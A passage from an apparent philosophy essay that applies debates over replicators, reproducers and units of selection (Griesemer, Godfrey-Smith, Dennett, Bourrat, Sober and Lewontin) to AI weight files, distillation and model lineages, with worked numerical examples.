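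### The counterexample of retroviruses

Godfrey-Smith accepts that material overlap is an important feature of many kinds of reproduction, but he denies that evolution requires it. His main counterexample is the retroviruses, which include HIV and carry their genes as RNA. A retrovirus infects a cell and copies its genetic sequence into the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes the viral genes back into RNA and makes the proteins for new viral coats. Apart from an occasional recycled molecule, all the matter in a new virus particle comes from the cell. Small variations still pass reliably from one virus to the next, and retroviruses clearly evolve.

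Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the form of its offspring without contributing matter. He argues that nothing in the logic of Darwinism rules it out. The developmental condition also seems too narrow to him, because viruses evolve even though they develop only in a stretched sense of the word.

Another of his examples is the LINE transposon, a stretch of DNA that can insert new copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. The cell makes an RNA copy of the transposon and uses it to build a couple of proteins. These proteins carry the RNA back into the nucleus, cut a chromosome and write the sequence into it as DNA. The cell also copies the transposon whenever it copies its chromosomes, and then half of the old DNA molecule goes into each new one. So the same stretch of DNA can multiply with or without material overlap. It would be strange to count only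 one of these routes in evolution, since both produce copies that can multiply in turn.

Prions are a more doubtful case. These misfolded proteins cause other proteins of the same kind to misfold in the same way, so only the fold is passed on. Godfrey-Smith suspects that this reshapes an existing protein rather than reproducing one. Distillation can raise the same doubt. If a developer trains an existing model on another model's answers until it picks up their tone, it isn't clear that the training has produced a new model, or that the other model has become a parent of the existing one.

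Godfrey-Smith also classifies reproducers by the machinery they use. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own. A collective reproducer has parts that can reproduce largely by their own means. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a chromosome, depends on another entity to reproduce it, or reproduces as part of a larger unit. He therefore uses "reproducer" more broadly than Griesemer does, and he extends the scaffolded category to culture.

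Copying a weight file is formal, because the original determines the numbers in the copy but contributes no matter, and scaffolded, because computers and engineers do the work. The file depends on its scaffolding even more than a retrovirus does, since a retrovirus carries the enzyme that copies its RNA into DNA. The closest parallel may be a virus with no enzymes of its own, in a cell that copies it because the copies are useful to the cell. Such a virus could still evolve if its copies varied and some did better than others.

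### Griesemer's reply and the case of synthetic yeast

Griesemer answered in 2014 that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the overlap condition. Babcock (2019), in *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, quotes Griesemer as calling his own project "heuristic and empirical". If a case shows little overlap, Griesemer recommends looking elsewhere for the material relations that explain how the offspring becomes organized. This is sensible advice for a biologist, but it means the overlap condition is no longer a strict test that a weight file could fail.

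Griesemer has another reply, which is about who owns the material. An animal makes the material in its food its own, so we don't say that its body still belongs to the food. On Babcock's reading, Griesemer thinks a retrovirus similarly takes ownership of material in the cell as it assembles new viruses. If so, the offspring get their matter from the parent, and the overlap condition holds.

Babcock applies this idea to a case very similar to copying weight files. The Sc2.0 project set out to synthesize the entire genome of baker's yeast. The researchers work from the yeast's known DNA sequence, and the chemical building blocks often come from a manufacturer, so a synthetic chromosome can match the natural one without containing any of its matter. The philosopher Monika Piotrowska holds that a genome built this way falls outside the original lineage. If she is right, nobody could bring back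 the woolly mammoth by synthesizing its genome from a recorded sequence.

Babcock disagrees. In his view, the researchers and their machines take ownership of the raw chemicals and do the reproducing, while the lineage continues through the information they copy. Something can therefore reproduce a genome without belonging to its lineage, as the lab equipment does with yeast. By the same reasoning, a data center could do the reproducing while the line of descent ran from one weight file to the next.

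That seems a fair description of what happens in a data center, but the idea of ownership badly weakens the overlap condition. A photocopier also takes in toner and paper before it makes them into a copy. If taking in material is enough, photocopying satisfies the condition too, and Griesemer introduced the condition partly to exclude photocopying.

Babcock also raises a problem for anyone who judges descent by information alone. Suppose scientists copy 99 percent of a yeast genome and generate the rest at random. Most people would probably call the result a descendant of the yeast. If the scientists copy only 1 percent, the answer is far less clear, and there is no obvious threshold between the two cases. Distilled models pose the same problem, since a developer may collect ten answers from the parent model or ten million.

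### What a weight file does and what other things do to it

A reproducee is an object that gets reproduced, whether or not it does any of the work. A reproducer, in the narrower sense used here, has some autonomy in its own reproduction, and a Darwinian individual has a high degree of control over it. An ordinary weight file is a reproducee. A model that writes and runs a program to copy its own weights comes closer to being a reproducer, but a deployment with tools and permissions does the copying, not the file alone.

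Material overlap may still be a good sign of a reproducer, even if reproducees can evolve without it, because a parent that builds working machinery into its offspring usually has considerable control over reproduction. Retroviruses show that requiring overlap is too strict for evolution in general. But they don't undermine Griesemer's reason for caring about overlap, which is that heredity always depends on some physical process, and a theory that mentions only the copied pattern will miss what that process contributes.

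How a weight file is copied can determine which differences survive. Suppose two fine-tuned models differ slightly, with one weight at 0.412 in the first and 0.414 in the second, and a hosting service rounds every weight to the nearest 0.05 to save memory. Both become 0.40. If rounding removes all their differences, the served copies are identical, and users can't favor one over the other even if one original was better. A service that stored the weights more precisely would preserve the difference, and selection could act on it. The original files are the same in both cases, so an explanation of the different outcomes has to include the rounding.

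## Godfrey-Smith: evolution can proceed without replicators

Griesemer replaces Dawkins's replicator with the reproducer, while Godfrey-Smith keeps the replicator but gives it a smaller role. *The Replicator in Retrospect* revises the concept in three ways, only one of which is a serious problem for the weight-centered view.

### Three revisions

Godfrey-Smith first drops the requirement that replicators replicate themselves. Dawkins often wrote as if genes copy themselves, build bodies and program what the bodies do. Lewontin objected in 1991 that genes can't make themselves any more than they can make a protein, since the cell's machinery does both. Godfrey-Smith agrees, and suggests "replicatee" would often be a better word. Bacteria do more or less replicate themselves, but an entity doesn't have to do so to count as a replicator. As *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out, even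 humans fail a strict test of self-replication, because they need mates and certain amino acids from food. These points support the earlier reply that a weight file, like DNA, needn't copy itself.

Godfrey-Smith then separates two things that people use replicators to explain. The first is how each generation rebuilds a complicated organism, which in his view takes the whole life cycle to explain. The second is why differences between parents reappear among their offspring, which he thinks is what replicators should be used to explain. In AI, chips, software and engineers help to explain why a new model works. The weights explain something narrower, such as why the fine-tunes of one base model write better French than the fine-tunes of another.

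Godfrey-Smith claims that natural selection needs heredity but not replicators. A population can evolve even when children differ a great deal from both their parents.

The arithmetic of selection supports him. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat (2014), in *How to Read 'Heritability' in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, uses a version of the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

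Δz̄ = h² Cov(ω, z) + E(Δz)

Here z is the trait, ω is an individual's reproductive success relative to the average, and h² is heritability. The first part is the change due to selection, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. For the earlier parents of sizes 0.75 and 1, h² is 0.2, the covariance is about 0.0179 and the second part is zero, so the rise is about 0.0036, as before. With perfect copying, h² would be 1 and the rise would be five times as large, so poor inheritance slows selection down but doesn't stop it.

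Godfrey-Smith also notes that a trait can evolve even if success isn't heritable. Suppose users favor brief models this year and stop caring next year. If brevity passes from parent to offspring, the second generation will still be briefer on average than the first.

In a 2011 exchange with Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that an imaginary population in which tall parents have tall children proves little until someone describes a mechanism with no hidden replicator. He also suggested that defenders of the replicator view could place such cases at the low end of a scale, where things are replicators only very slightly.

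### Why a copied weight file counts as a replicator

To define replication, Godfrey-Smith begins with the copy. Y is a replicate of X if and only if:

1. X and Y are similar in the relevant respects.
2. X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity.

A photocopied page meets the definition, even though the photocopier does nearly all the copying. A copied weight file also meets it, because it holds the same numbers as the original, and if one number in the original had been different, the corresponding number in the copy would have been different too. The definition doesn't require the copy to share matter with the original, or the copying machinery to have evolved for the purpose.

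It does exclude things that merely recur. Every human generation has thumbs, but a parent's thumb doesn't cause the shape of a child's. Similarly, models trained from scratch on English text can all spell "because", and older models need not have contributed to that ability.

A merged model is not a replicate of either parent. Godfrey-Smith says the same of sexual offspring, because neither parent alone is responsible for the overall similarity. A part can still be a replicate, such as the mitochondria a child inherits from its mother. Likewise, if an engineer takes several layers unchanged from one parent model, those layers are replicates.

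Godfrey-Smith therefore has no reason to deny that weight files are replicators. The disagreement is over whether AI evolution requires them, which depends on the ways models can descend from other models without anyone copying weights.

### From DNA to protein and back

In real cells, the sequence of a stretch of DNA determines the sequence of a protein, and nothing translates the protein back into DNA. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism that can do both:

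1. The organism inherits DNA and uses it to make proteins.
2. The DNA breaks down, and the proteins regulate themselves.
3. At the end of the life cycle, the organism makes new DNA from the sequences of its proteins and passes it on.

Each gene variant now exists as DNA and then as protein, and an error at either stage can reach the next generation. The protein isn't similar to the DNA, so it isn't a replicate of it. The new DNA is a replicate of the old DNA if we allow an indirect causal link. By the same reasoning, each generation's proteins are replicates of the previous generation's. We seem to be counting one variant twice, so Godfrey-Smith suggests treating the whole series as a "replicator sequence".

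Birdsong is similar. A young bird hears a song as sound waves, stores it in its brain, and then sings it to other birds. Godfrey-Smith considers such songs good candidates for replicators, though less clear ones than genes.

He then imagines more physical forms and more outside influences, each of which can alter what comes next. As their number grows, it becomes less true that any earlier thing was responsible for a later one's resemblance to it. In the extreme case, all we can say is that the whole network somehow passes differences on. He thinks a lot of human culture is like this.

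### A habit that passes through text

Distillation is a real counterpart to this example. Suppose a model often asks a clarifying question before it answers. A developer trains a student model on 100,000 of its responses, and the student picks up the habit, which has passed from weights to text and back to weights. If an editor had deleted half of the questions from the text before training, the student would have inherited that change, much as a young bird would inherit a mistake in a song.

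Replication is harder to find here because the student's weights need not match the teacher's anywhere, whereas the imaginary organism's DNA has the same sequence at the end as at the start. The two sets of weights are alike only in what they make a model do. We can call the student a replicate of the teacher with respect to this habit, but the teacher's weights have not been copied.

The link weakens when developers combine several teachers. For simplicity, the table below assumes that a student model produces questions at the average rate found in its training answers.

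| Source of the training answers | Student's rate | Student's rate if one teacher had lacked the habit |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, which asks in 90% of answers | 90% | 0% |
| Three teachers in equal shares, which ask in 90%, 50% and 10% | 50% | 33%, if it was the 50% teacher |
| Fifty teachers in equal shares, which each ask in 50% | 50% | 49% |

With one teacher, the habit clearly came from that model. With three, the student exactly matches the middle teacher, but two thirds of its training answers came from the others, so the match is largely an accident of averaging. With fifty, no single teacher makes a noticeable difference, and it no longer makes sense to ask which model the student replicated. There is no sharp line between these cases.

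Selection can still operate among the fifty models. Suppose half of them ask questions in 80 percent of their answers and the other half in 20 percent. If both halves supplied the same amount of training text, the students would ask questions in 50 percent of their answers. If users prefer the models that ask more, and those models therefore supply 60 percent of the text, the students' rate rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent.

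However, if all the students learn from this one pool, they will all ask at the same rate, and selection will have no differences to act on. For the process to continue, students must learn more from some teachers than from others and resemble their own teachers more than they resemble other models, which is all the heredity Godfrey-Smith requires. So heredity is possible in a range of cases between learning from one model and learning from everything at once, even though no single model is being replicated.

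These cases come close to the mechanism Dennett asked for. He could answer that replicators are still involved, since a developer normally stores and copies each teacher's weight file to run it. That is true, but the student doesn't inherit the teacher's habit through this copying, which only reproduces the teacher.

A defender could also say that information passes intact through all the stages. Dennett takes this view of genes, which he compares to poems. In his thought experiment, a computer combines the sequenced genomes of Herb and Alice, as ordinary reproduction would, and a laboratory builds DNA from the result and uses it to make a baby, Hal. Godfrey-Smith agrees that Hal is their child, which fits his acceptance of formal reproduction. But he denies that reproduction is therefore a transfer of information, because people can use computers to do things that normally happen in some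 other way.

To show that information can be the wrong description, Godfrey-Smith compares a spy who sends an encoded blueprint of a submarine with one who smuggles out a single crucial part from which engineers work out the rest. He has also imagined organisms that hand down samples of their proteins, rather than DNA that specifies them. Copying a weight file is more like sending the blueprint. Distillation is more like handing over the part or the protein samples, because the student model gets examples of behavior and must be trained to reach weights that produce more of it.

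### Genes with interests and strategies

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith warns against describing evolution as a contest among genes that have interests and pursue strategies. He calls this an agential view, and thinks its mix of the literal and the metaphorical has a peculiar psychological power. He borrows the biologist Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He thinks the idea that evolution needs a lasting replicator is appealing partly because of the idea that it needs a lasting beneficiary.

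Dennett replied that biologists use agential language everywhere, for instance to study the arms race between transposons and the genetic elements that suppress them. He had expected the book to list cases where this language misled researchers, but found none. He also noted that Godfrey-Smith uses such language himself when he writes about "reproductive interests".

The biologist David Queller defended the practice with a puzzle about whether selection will favor a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. A full sibling has a one-half chance of sharing the gene by descent, and a half sibling has a one-quarter chance. The gene gains 0.5 and loses 0.75, so selection won't favor it. A full genetic model would take much longer to work through. Yet Queller agreed with Godfrey-Smith that evolution doesn't, in theory, require highly faithful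 replicators, so the agential view doesn't depend on the claim that it does.

Godfrey-Smith concedes that he has no general argument against a rule of thumb that works, and that he hasn't tallied its successes and failures. But he offers a case, from a 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, where looking for a selfish beneficiary gives the wrong answer. Two different genes, A and B, each make an organism help its neighbors. Organisms that carry both die. Suppose each organism would have 5 offspring without any helping, and that helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases the neighbor's by 3. If A-carriers live beside B-carriers, each has 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 offspring. Organisms with neither gene live beside their own kind and have 5.

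Both genes spread, although help from an A-carrier never reaches another A-carrier. Someone looking for a single gene that benefits from the help it causes would expect helping to die out. A defender can call A and B partners, but Godfrey-Smith thinks this adds nothing true to the facts that the two kinds of helper live together and benefit each other.

The same thing could happen with AI models. If a transcription model from one company and a chat model from another work well together in an app, each can make the other more popular. Both weight files then spread without any copy having to directly help another copy of the same file. Haig's strategist, a set of copies that promote one another, would be hard to find here unless we counted the indirect help that copies of one model give each other by making the other model more popular.

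Agential language can also mislead people about AI in a way that it can't about genes, because a deployed model may pursue goals in a fairly ordinary sense, for example when a user asks it to book a flight. If someone says that weights "want" to be copied, a listener could easily think this means the model is trying to get itself copied.

### Culture without accurate copying

Godfrey-Smith suspects that real cultural replicators are rare, or confined to theoretically unimportant things like photocopies. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of culture, argue that culture can adapt without replicators. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd 2002) responds to cognitive anthropologists who say that ideas have no sharp boundaries, that people copy them badly, and that each learner reconstructs an idea by inference. Human minds also favor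 certain versions of ideas, known as attractors. The anthropologists concluded that selective learning could not sustain traditions or improve them step by step.

Henrich and Boyd accept these premises for the sake of argument and use three models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first, strong attractors sort a continuous range of ideas into a few types, so the population behaves as if it contained replicators, and weak selective learning determines which type wins. In the second, people copy inaccurately but the population still preserves its traditions. The third gives conditions under which skills improve cumulatively even though learners receive incomplete information and fill in the rest.

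Unreliable copying can still preserve a tradition. Suppose there are two ways to tie a knot, everyone uses the same one, and a learner misperceives any one demonstration 20 percent of the time. Learners who watch one person will get the knot wrong 20 percent of the time, but those who watch eleven people and adopt the version they seem to see most often will get it wrong only about 1.2 percent of the time. The tradition is far more stable than any single act of copying, and no one demonstrator is responsible for that stability.

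Improvement is also possible if learners can tell who is best. A company might distill 1,000 students from its best model. If their scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average 10 points below the teacher's score and a standard deviation of 5 points, the best student should score about 16 points above the average student, and so about 6 points above the teacher. The company can then use that student as the next teacher. With only 20 students, the best should score about 9 points above average, slightly below the teacher. Inaccurate copying can therefore produce steady progress or steady decline, depending on how many copies the company can choose from. Progress also requires that the best student's advantage be real and teachable rather than luck on the test.

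Blending limits evolution without replicators. If each offspring takes the average of two randomly chosen parents, the variance of the population halves every generation, so something must keep adding new differences for evolution to continue. Copying errors can do that, which is why they help in the example of the 1,000 students.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have largely abandoned memetics, the study of culture as a population of cultural replicators called memes, and absorbed some of its insights into other evolutionary approaches. This shows that people can study cultural evolution productively without first finding replicators, though it doesn't prove that culture has none.

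### Does selection need perfect inheritance?

Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?*, gives the most careful version of the earlier reply on behalf of replicators, that only perfect copying shows what selection does on its own. He distinguishes a contextual perspective, which looks at selection mixed with other causes of change, from a pure perspective, which isolates it. Godfrey-Smith is right from the contextual perspective, but the pure perspective requires perfect inheritance, because imperfect inheritance always creates new differences, which Bourrat classes as mutation.

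In his main example, one individual has height 2 and leaves two offspring, and another has height 4 and leaves four. The offspring resemble their parents imperfectly, and the average height rises from 3 to 3.38. These numbers alone don't show what caused the rise. If the parents have different inherited constitutions and pass them on with errors, selection and mutation both contribute. But the parents may have identical constitutions, with the taller one living where there is more food. If its offspring stay nearby, they will be tall too. Bourrat denies that this second case is selection, even though the offspring resemble their parents.

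This warning applies to AI. A company with more chips than its rivals may train larger models than they do year after year, so its later models resemble its earlier ones in size. The resemblance could come entirely from the company's resources, with nothing passing from one model to the next. Models in the same family on Hugging Face may also resemble each other because one team made several of them with the same tools.

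Bourrat's example also suggests a way to defend the idea of replicators, which is to look for something perfectly inherited that underlies an imperfectly inherited trait. In the case of the unequal food supply, height varies from parent to offspring but the inherited constitution never changes. Similarly, two deployments of one AI checkpoint may behave differently because they have different system prompts, although their weights are identical. In distillation, however, the student approximately resembles the teacher without having identical weights.

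Bourrat points out that a closer look can also make inheritance seem less perfect, because a coarse description may treat parent and offspring as identical while a finer one shows differences. Suppose we sort models into those that usually ask clarifying questions and those that usually don't. A teacher that asks them 90 percent of the time and a student that asks them 84 percent of the time belong to the same type, so the type has been inherited perfectly, but measuring to the nearest percentage point shows a difference. A defender of the replicator view can thus find replicators in almost any lineage by choosing broad enough types, but these replicators are kinds of behavior, not weight files.

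### Selection before reproduction

Selection of a sort can occur even when nothing reproduces. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) gives an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar turns to clay while its quartz grains survive, so the remaining grains are more resistant on average. Companies do something similar when they retire unpopular models and keep popular ones running.

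Bourrat's paper on heritability shows how much survival can contribute to evolution. In a population of 5,000, half are type A, with a 70 percent chance of surviving each round, and half are type B, with a 30 percent chance. Each survivor has one offspring, which is equally likely to be A or B whatever its parent was. After one round there are 1,750 surviving As and 750 surviving Bs, plus 1,250 offspring of each type, so A's share has risen from 50 to 60 percent. In Bourrat's simulation, A's share levels off at roughly 62 percent. He concludes that heritability should include the resemblance between an individual and its later self. By this standard, a checkpoint that stays in service for years contributes to evolution even if nobody builds on it.

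A series of six simulations in *From survivors to replicators* shows that survival alone produces only limited evolution. Most begin with about 5,000 individuals whose chances of surviving each round range from 0 to 99 percent.

| What the simulation adds | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing: individuals only survive or die | The population dies out |
| One individual that can have offspring, which cannot have offspring themselves | The population dies out, but later |
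| Up to 20% of offspring inherit the ability to reproduce | The population recovers, but the best survivors level off at about 5% of it |
| Offspring also inherit their parent's survival rate exactly | The best survivors take over |
| Mutations can raise or lower how often and how accurately the ability to reproduce passes on | Both rise above 99% |
| Everyone reproduces, and mutations can change survival and how accurately it passes on | Accuracy reaches its maximum, and then survival does |

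Accurate copying evolved in the simulations even though half of the mutations made copying worse. This supports Griesemer's view that replication comes last. In *Selection without replicators*, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave also start their account of the origin of genes from a stage with no replicators.

But the last simulation also shows why replicators matter. Selection began before there were any, but over about 130,000 rounds of inaccurate copying it raised the average chance of survival only from 50 to 57.5 percent. Once copying became accurate and replicators appeared, that chance rose quickly to the maximum.

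For weight files, this order was reversed. Bourrat's populations took many thousands of rounds to evolve accurate copying, but AI models had it from the beginning. Computers could copy files exactly long before anyone trained a large language model, so selection among models can't explain why the copying is so accurate.

### What open-ended evolution may require

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry thought that evolution needs accurate copying and indefinite hereditary replicators to keep producing new things. Indefinite replicators can pass on an indefinitely large number of different forms, while limited ones can pass on only a few. A weight file easily qualifies as indefinite, since a file with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible states, and a computer can copy any of them.

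Godfrey-Smith criticizes Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's basic definition of a replicator but takes their larger point seriously. He allows that inheritance without replicators might play only a limited role in worlds like ours, since nucleic acids seem to be the only chemicals that can reliably transmit an open-ended range of forms. Human language was the only other system that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry considered comparably powerful.

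That exception matters for distillation because the student learns largely from text. A set of answers can convey an indefinitely large number of habits and skills, though the student may learn them imperfectly. So by Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's standard, distillation isn't limited to a few simple traits just because it copies no weights. Whether distillation is accurate enough to build up complex abilities over many generations is an empirical question.

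Other defenders of the replicator have tried to say which replicators matter. In 2008 Geoffrey Hodgson, an economist, and Thorbjørn Knudsen, who studies organizations, argued that the usual conditions of causation, similarity and transfer of information are too broad, and that a "generative replicator" must also turn signals from its environment into instructions for development, which a photocopied page cannot do. They connected this ability with evolution's potential to produce greater complexity. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), a reply to Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, similarly distinguishes a code that is actively interpreted to assemble a new individual from a description that is passively copied.

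Ordinary weight files meet only part of this stricter standard. A computer copies the file passively and interprets the weights when it runs the model, but the result is usually an answer for a user, not instructions for building another model. A model that writes training material for its successor comes closer, but the successor then inherits through text rather than through the exact copying that made weight files look like good replicators.

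## The objection that weight-level accounts only keep the books

Suppose a weight file's share of all running copies rises from 20 to 30 percent in a year. Users may have preferred its answers, or a phone maker may have installed it on every new handset. The count of copies would be the same either way. According to the bookkeeping objection, gene-level accounts of evolution have the same weakness, because gene frequencies record the results of selection but not its causes. Someone who makes this objection can accept that genes and weight files are replicators but reject the further claim that competition among replicators is the best description of selection.

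The philosopher William Wimsatt made an early version of the objection in 1980. He accepted gene frequencies as a way to keep track of evolution, but not as proof that selection acts on genes. He held that a unit of selection must differ from its rivals in fitness (expected reproductive success) in a way that doesn't depend on context, and that its parts must not already show such differences. Genes often fail this test, because a gene that helps in one combination can do harm in another. Two years later, the philosopher Elliott Sober and Lewontin worked out such a case in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*.

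In *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), Gould accused gene selectionists of confusing bookkeeping with causality. Genes are convenient units for tracking evolution because they last so long, but in his view that doesn't make them the things selection acts on.

### How selection can disappear from gene frequencies

Sober and Lewontin considered a gene for which individuals with two different variants do best. Sickle-cell anemia is the standard example. In places with malaria, people with one sickle-cell variant and one normal variant have some protection against it. People with two normal variants lack that protection, and people with two sickle-cell variants have a serious blood disease.

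Call the two variants A and a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of AA individuals survive to breed, along with all Aa individuals and 20 percent of aa individuals. Let p be A's share of all copies of the gene and q be a's share. If mating is random, any copy has a chance p of sharing a body with an A and a chance q of sharing it with an a. The average fitness of each variant is therefore:

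W(A) = 0.9p + 1.0q

W(a) = 1.0p + 0.2q

The frequencies stop changing when these averages are equal, which happens when 0.8q = 0.1p. A is then eight times as common as a, so q is 1/9 and both averages are about 0.911. The table follows 8,100 fertilized eggs through one generation at these frequencies.

| | AA | Aa | aa | Copies of A | Copies of a | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 6,400 | 1,600 | 100 | 14,400 | 1,800 | 1/9 |
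| After selection | 5,760 | 1,600 | 20 | 13,120 | 1,640 | 1/9 |

Selection has removed 720 individuals, including four fifths of the aa group, but a's share has not changed. Someone who looked only at A and a would find them equally fit and conclude that there was no selection, because the frequencies would be the same in a population where nobody died young.

Sober and Lewontin also argued that a cause can't raise the chance of its effect in some contexts and lower it in others. Replacing A with a raises survival from 0.9 to 1.0 if the other copy is an A, but lowers it from 1.0 to 0.2 if the other copy is an a. The figure of 0.911 averages over these opposite effects and doesn't describe what a does in any actual individual. They therefore regarded such averages as artifacts of the calculation.

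### Two models that work in pairs

The same numbers fit a hypothetical company that sells a writing service. The company has two AI models, M and N, and gives each customer a random pair of copies, one to write and one to review. Each month, the renewal rate is 90 percent for customers with two copies of M, 20 percent for those with two copies of N, and 100 percent for those with one of each. Mixed pairs do best because each model catches mistakes that the other misses, and it makes no difference which one writes. The company then makes new random pairs, using M and N in the same proportions as among the copies that customers kept.

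| N's share of copies | Average success of M | Average success of N |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.901 | 0.992 |
| 11.1% (1/9) | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| 50% | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| 90% | 0.990 | 0.280 |

When N is rare, nearly all its copies work beside M, and N looks like the better file. When half of the copies are N, M looks much better, even though neither file has changed. The averages depend on the mix of partners as well as on the files, so a manager who saw only the averages could easily be wrong about which model to keep.

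The example depends on the models working together. If every customer gets one model working alone, a file's success is the success of its deployments, and the bookkeeping objection is much weaker. The model's system prompt can still matter, but a single model with fixed settings has no counterpart to the second copy of the gene.

### Treating the partner as part of the environment

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher answered Sober and Lewontin in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) by counting other genes as part of a gene's environment, as Haig later did. They argued that we should group the copies of A by their partners rather than average over all of them.

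Selection favors A among copies paired with an a, where A has a fitness of 1.0 and a has 0.2. It favors a among copies paired with an A, where A has a fitness of 0.9 and a has 1.0. At equilibrium, A's share rises from 88.9 to 97.6 percent in the first group and falls from 88.9 to 87.8 percent in the second. The fall is much smaller, but the second group is eight times as large, so the two changes cancel out.

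This solves the problem of the disappearing selection. It also meets Sober and Lewontin's requirement for causes, since each variant now has a consistent effect within each environment. The same is true of the writing service, where the better file to put beside either M or N is the other one.

Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that every selection process has a gene-level description at least as good as any other, and that "targets of selection" don't exist. The philosopher Ken Waters defended a more moderate pluralism in 1991. He thinks selection is a real force that acts on something, but denies that there is only one correct account of what it acts on. We can count the partner gene as part of what selection acts on or part of its surroundings, and the causes are the same either way.

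Waters also rejects the rule that a cause can't have opposite effects in different contexts. That seems right, since a vaccine can prevent thousands of deaths even if it endangers a few people with an allergy. In 1990 he, Sterelny and Kitcher urged biologists and philosophers to stop "quibbling about the real unit of selection".

### Translating between files and pairs

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, show exactly how the two kinds of description are related. They imagine individuals of two types that form groups of size n, reproduce and then separate. The individuals can be animals in a social group or genes in a body. For a group that contains i members of the first type, one can describe success in either of two ways:

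- By member: αᵢ is the average number of copies that each member of the first type leaves, and βᵢ is the number that each member of the second type leaves.
- By group: πᵢ is the total number of copies that the group leaves, and φᵢ is the first type's share of them.

Anyone who has one pair of numbers can calculate the other:

πᵢ = iαᵢ + (n − i)βᵢ and φᵢ = iαᵢ / πᵢ

αᵢ = φᵢπᵢ / i and βᵢ = (1 − φᵢ)πᵢ / (n − i)

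In the writing service, n is 2 and i is the number of copies of M in a pair.

| Pair | Copies left by the pair (π) | M's share (φ) | Copies left per M (α) | Copies left per N (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Ns | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 2.0 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two Ms | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | – |

The columns for pairs and the columns for single models contain the same information, but each makes different facts easier to see. The π column shows directly that mixed pairs do best. The outcome of random pairing is easier to predict by imagining a copy joining a partner that is already in place. If the partner is an N, an M would leave 1.0 copies and another N only 0.2. If the partner is an M, an N would leave 1.0 copies and another M 0.9. Each model therefore becomes more common when it is rare, and the company will end up with both.

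Comparing partners within a pair can give the wrong answer about which trait will spread. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith imagine a contest for two-person bicycles with a prize of $20, which the riders share equally. Each rider can spend $1 on special shoes. A team has no chance of winning without the shoes, a 50 percent chance if one rider wears them, and a 100 percent chance if both do. In a mixed team, the rider with the shoes makes $4 on average and the other makes $5. But a rider does better by buying the shoes whatever the partner does, making $9 instead of $5 if the partner has them, and an average of $4 instead of nothing if the partner doesn't. If payoffs determine reproduction and teams form at random, riders who buy the shoes take over the population.

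How a pair's copies are divided between its members can matter as much as how many copies the pair leaves. Some genes get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose the writing company similarly favors M, so that 70 percent of the copies it makes for mixed pairs are copies of M. A mixed pair still leaves 2.0 copies, but 1.4 of them are M and 0.6 are N. An M now leaves more copies than an N would with either partner, so M takes over and the mixed pairs disappear, even though customers like them best.

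Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the two descriptions, even for a single case, and deliberately leave open whether selection on groups is a causal force. The translation therefore answers the objection that gene-level descriptions get the numbers wrong. It doesn't answer the bookkeeping objection, which is about causes, because two descriptions can give all the same numbers while only one of them identifies the cause.

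### Whether gene-level models borrow their causes

Lloyd (2005) makes roughly this objection to gene-level models in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*. She argues that these models get their causal content from interactors, the entities that meet the environment as wholes. Sterelny and Kitcher calculate the fitness of allele A from the fitnesses of the genotypes AA and Aa, which biologists learn by studying organisms. Calling the partner allele an "environment" renames a cause that biologists had already found at a higher level.

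One of her main examples is t, a gene variant in house mice that Lewontin and Leslie Dunn studied around 1960. Males with one copy of t pass it on in well over 80 percent of their sperm, instead of the usual 50 percent. Males with two copies are sterile. Even allowing for both effects, t was rarer than Lewontin and Dunn expected. They traced much of the shortfall to the small groups in which house mice breed. When all the males in a group have two copies of t, the females can't have young and the group dies out. Selection was therefore acting at three levels: among sperm, among mice and among groups.

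Waters can describe all this from the standpoint of a single gene copy by specifying its partner, the sex of the mouse and the makeup of the group. Lloyd asks how he knows to include the group. Lewontin and Dunn learned that it mattered by studying whether groups die out. This is research into interactors, which Waters and his coauthors had dismissed as quibbling.

Sterelny and Kitcher also borrow a method for finding interactors called screening off, which the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed in 1982. One factor screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change what we expect to happen, but learning the first does change it when we already know the second. A deployment's behavior plausibly screens off its weights. If two models with different weights gave identical answers at the same speed and price, customers would have no reason to prefer either. But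 the weights help cause the behavior, so screening off identifies the nearest cause of success without showing that it is the only one.

Lloyd seems right that nobody could have built the gene-level model of the mice without learning about the groups, but that may not make the group-level description more fundamental. Lewontin and Dunn looked for dying groups because t was rarer than their calculations predicted, so a gene frequency helped lead them to the cause. The writing company could likewise keep a log of how each copy of M and N does, and work out the success of pairs from it. But the log would have to record each copy's partner, so it would no longer be about weight files alone.

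### What it takes to predict the next round

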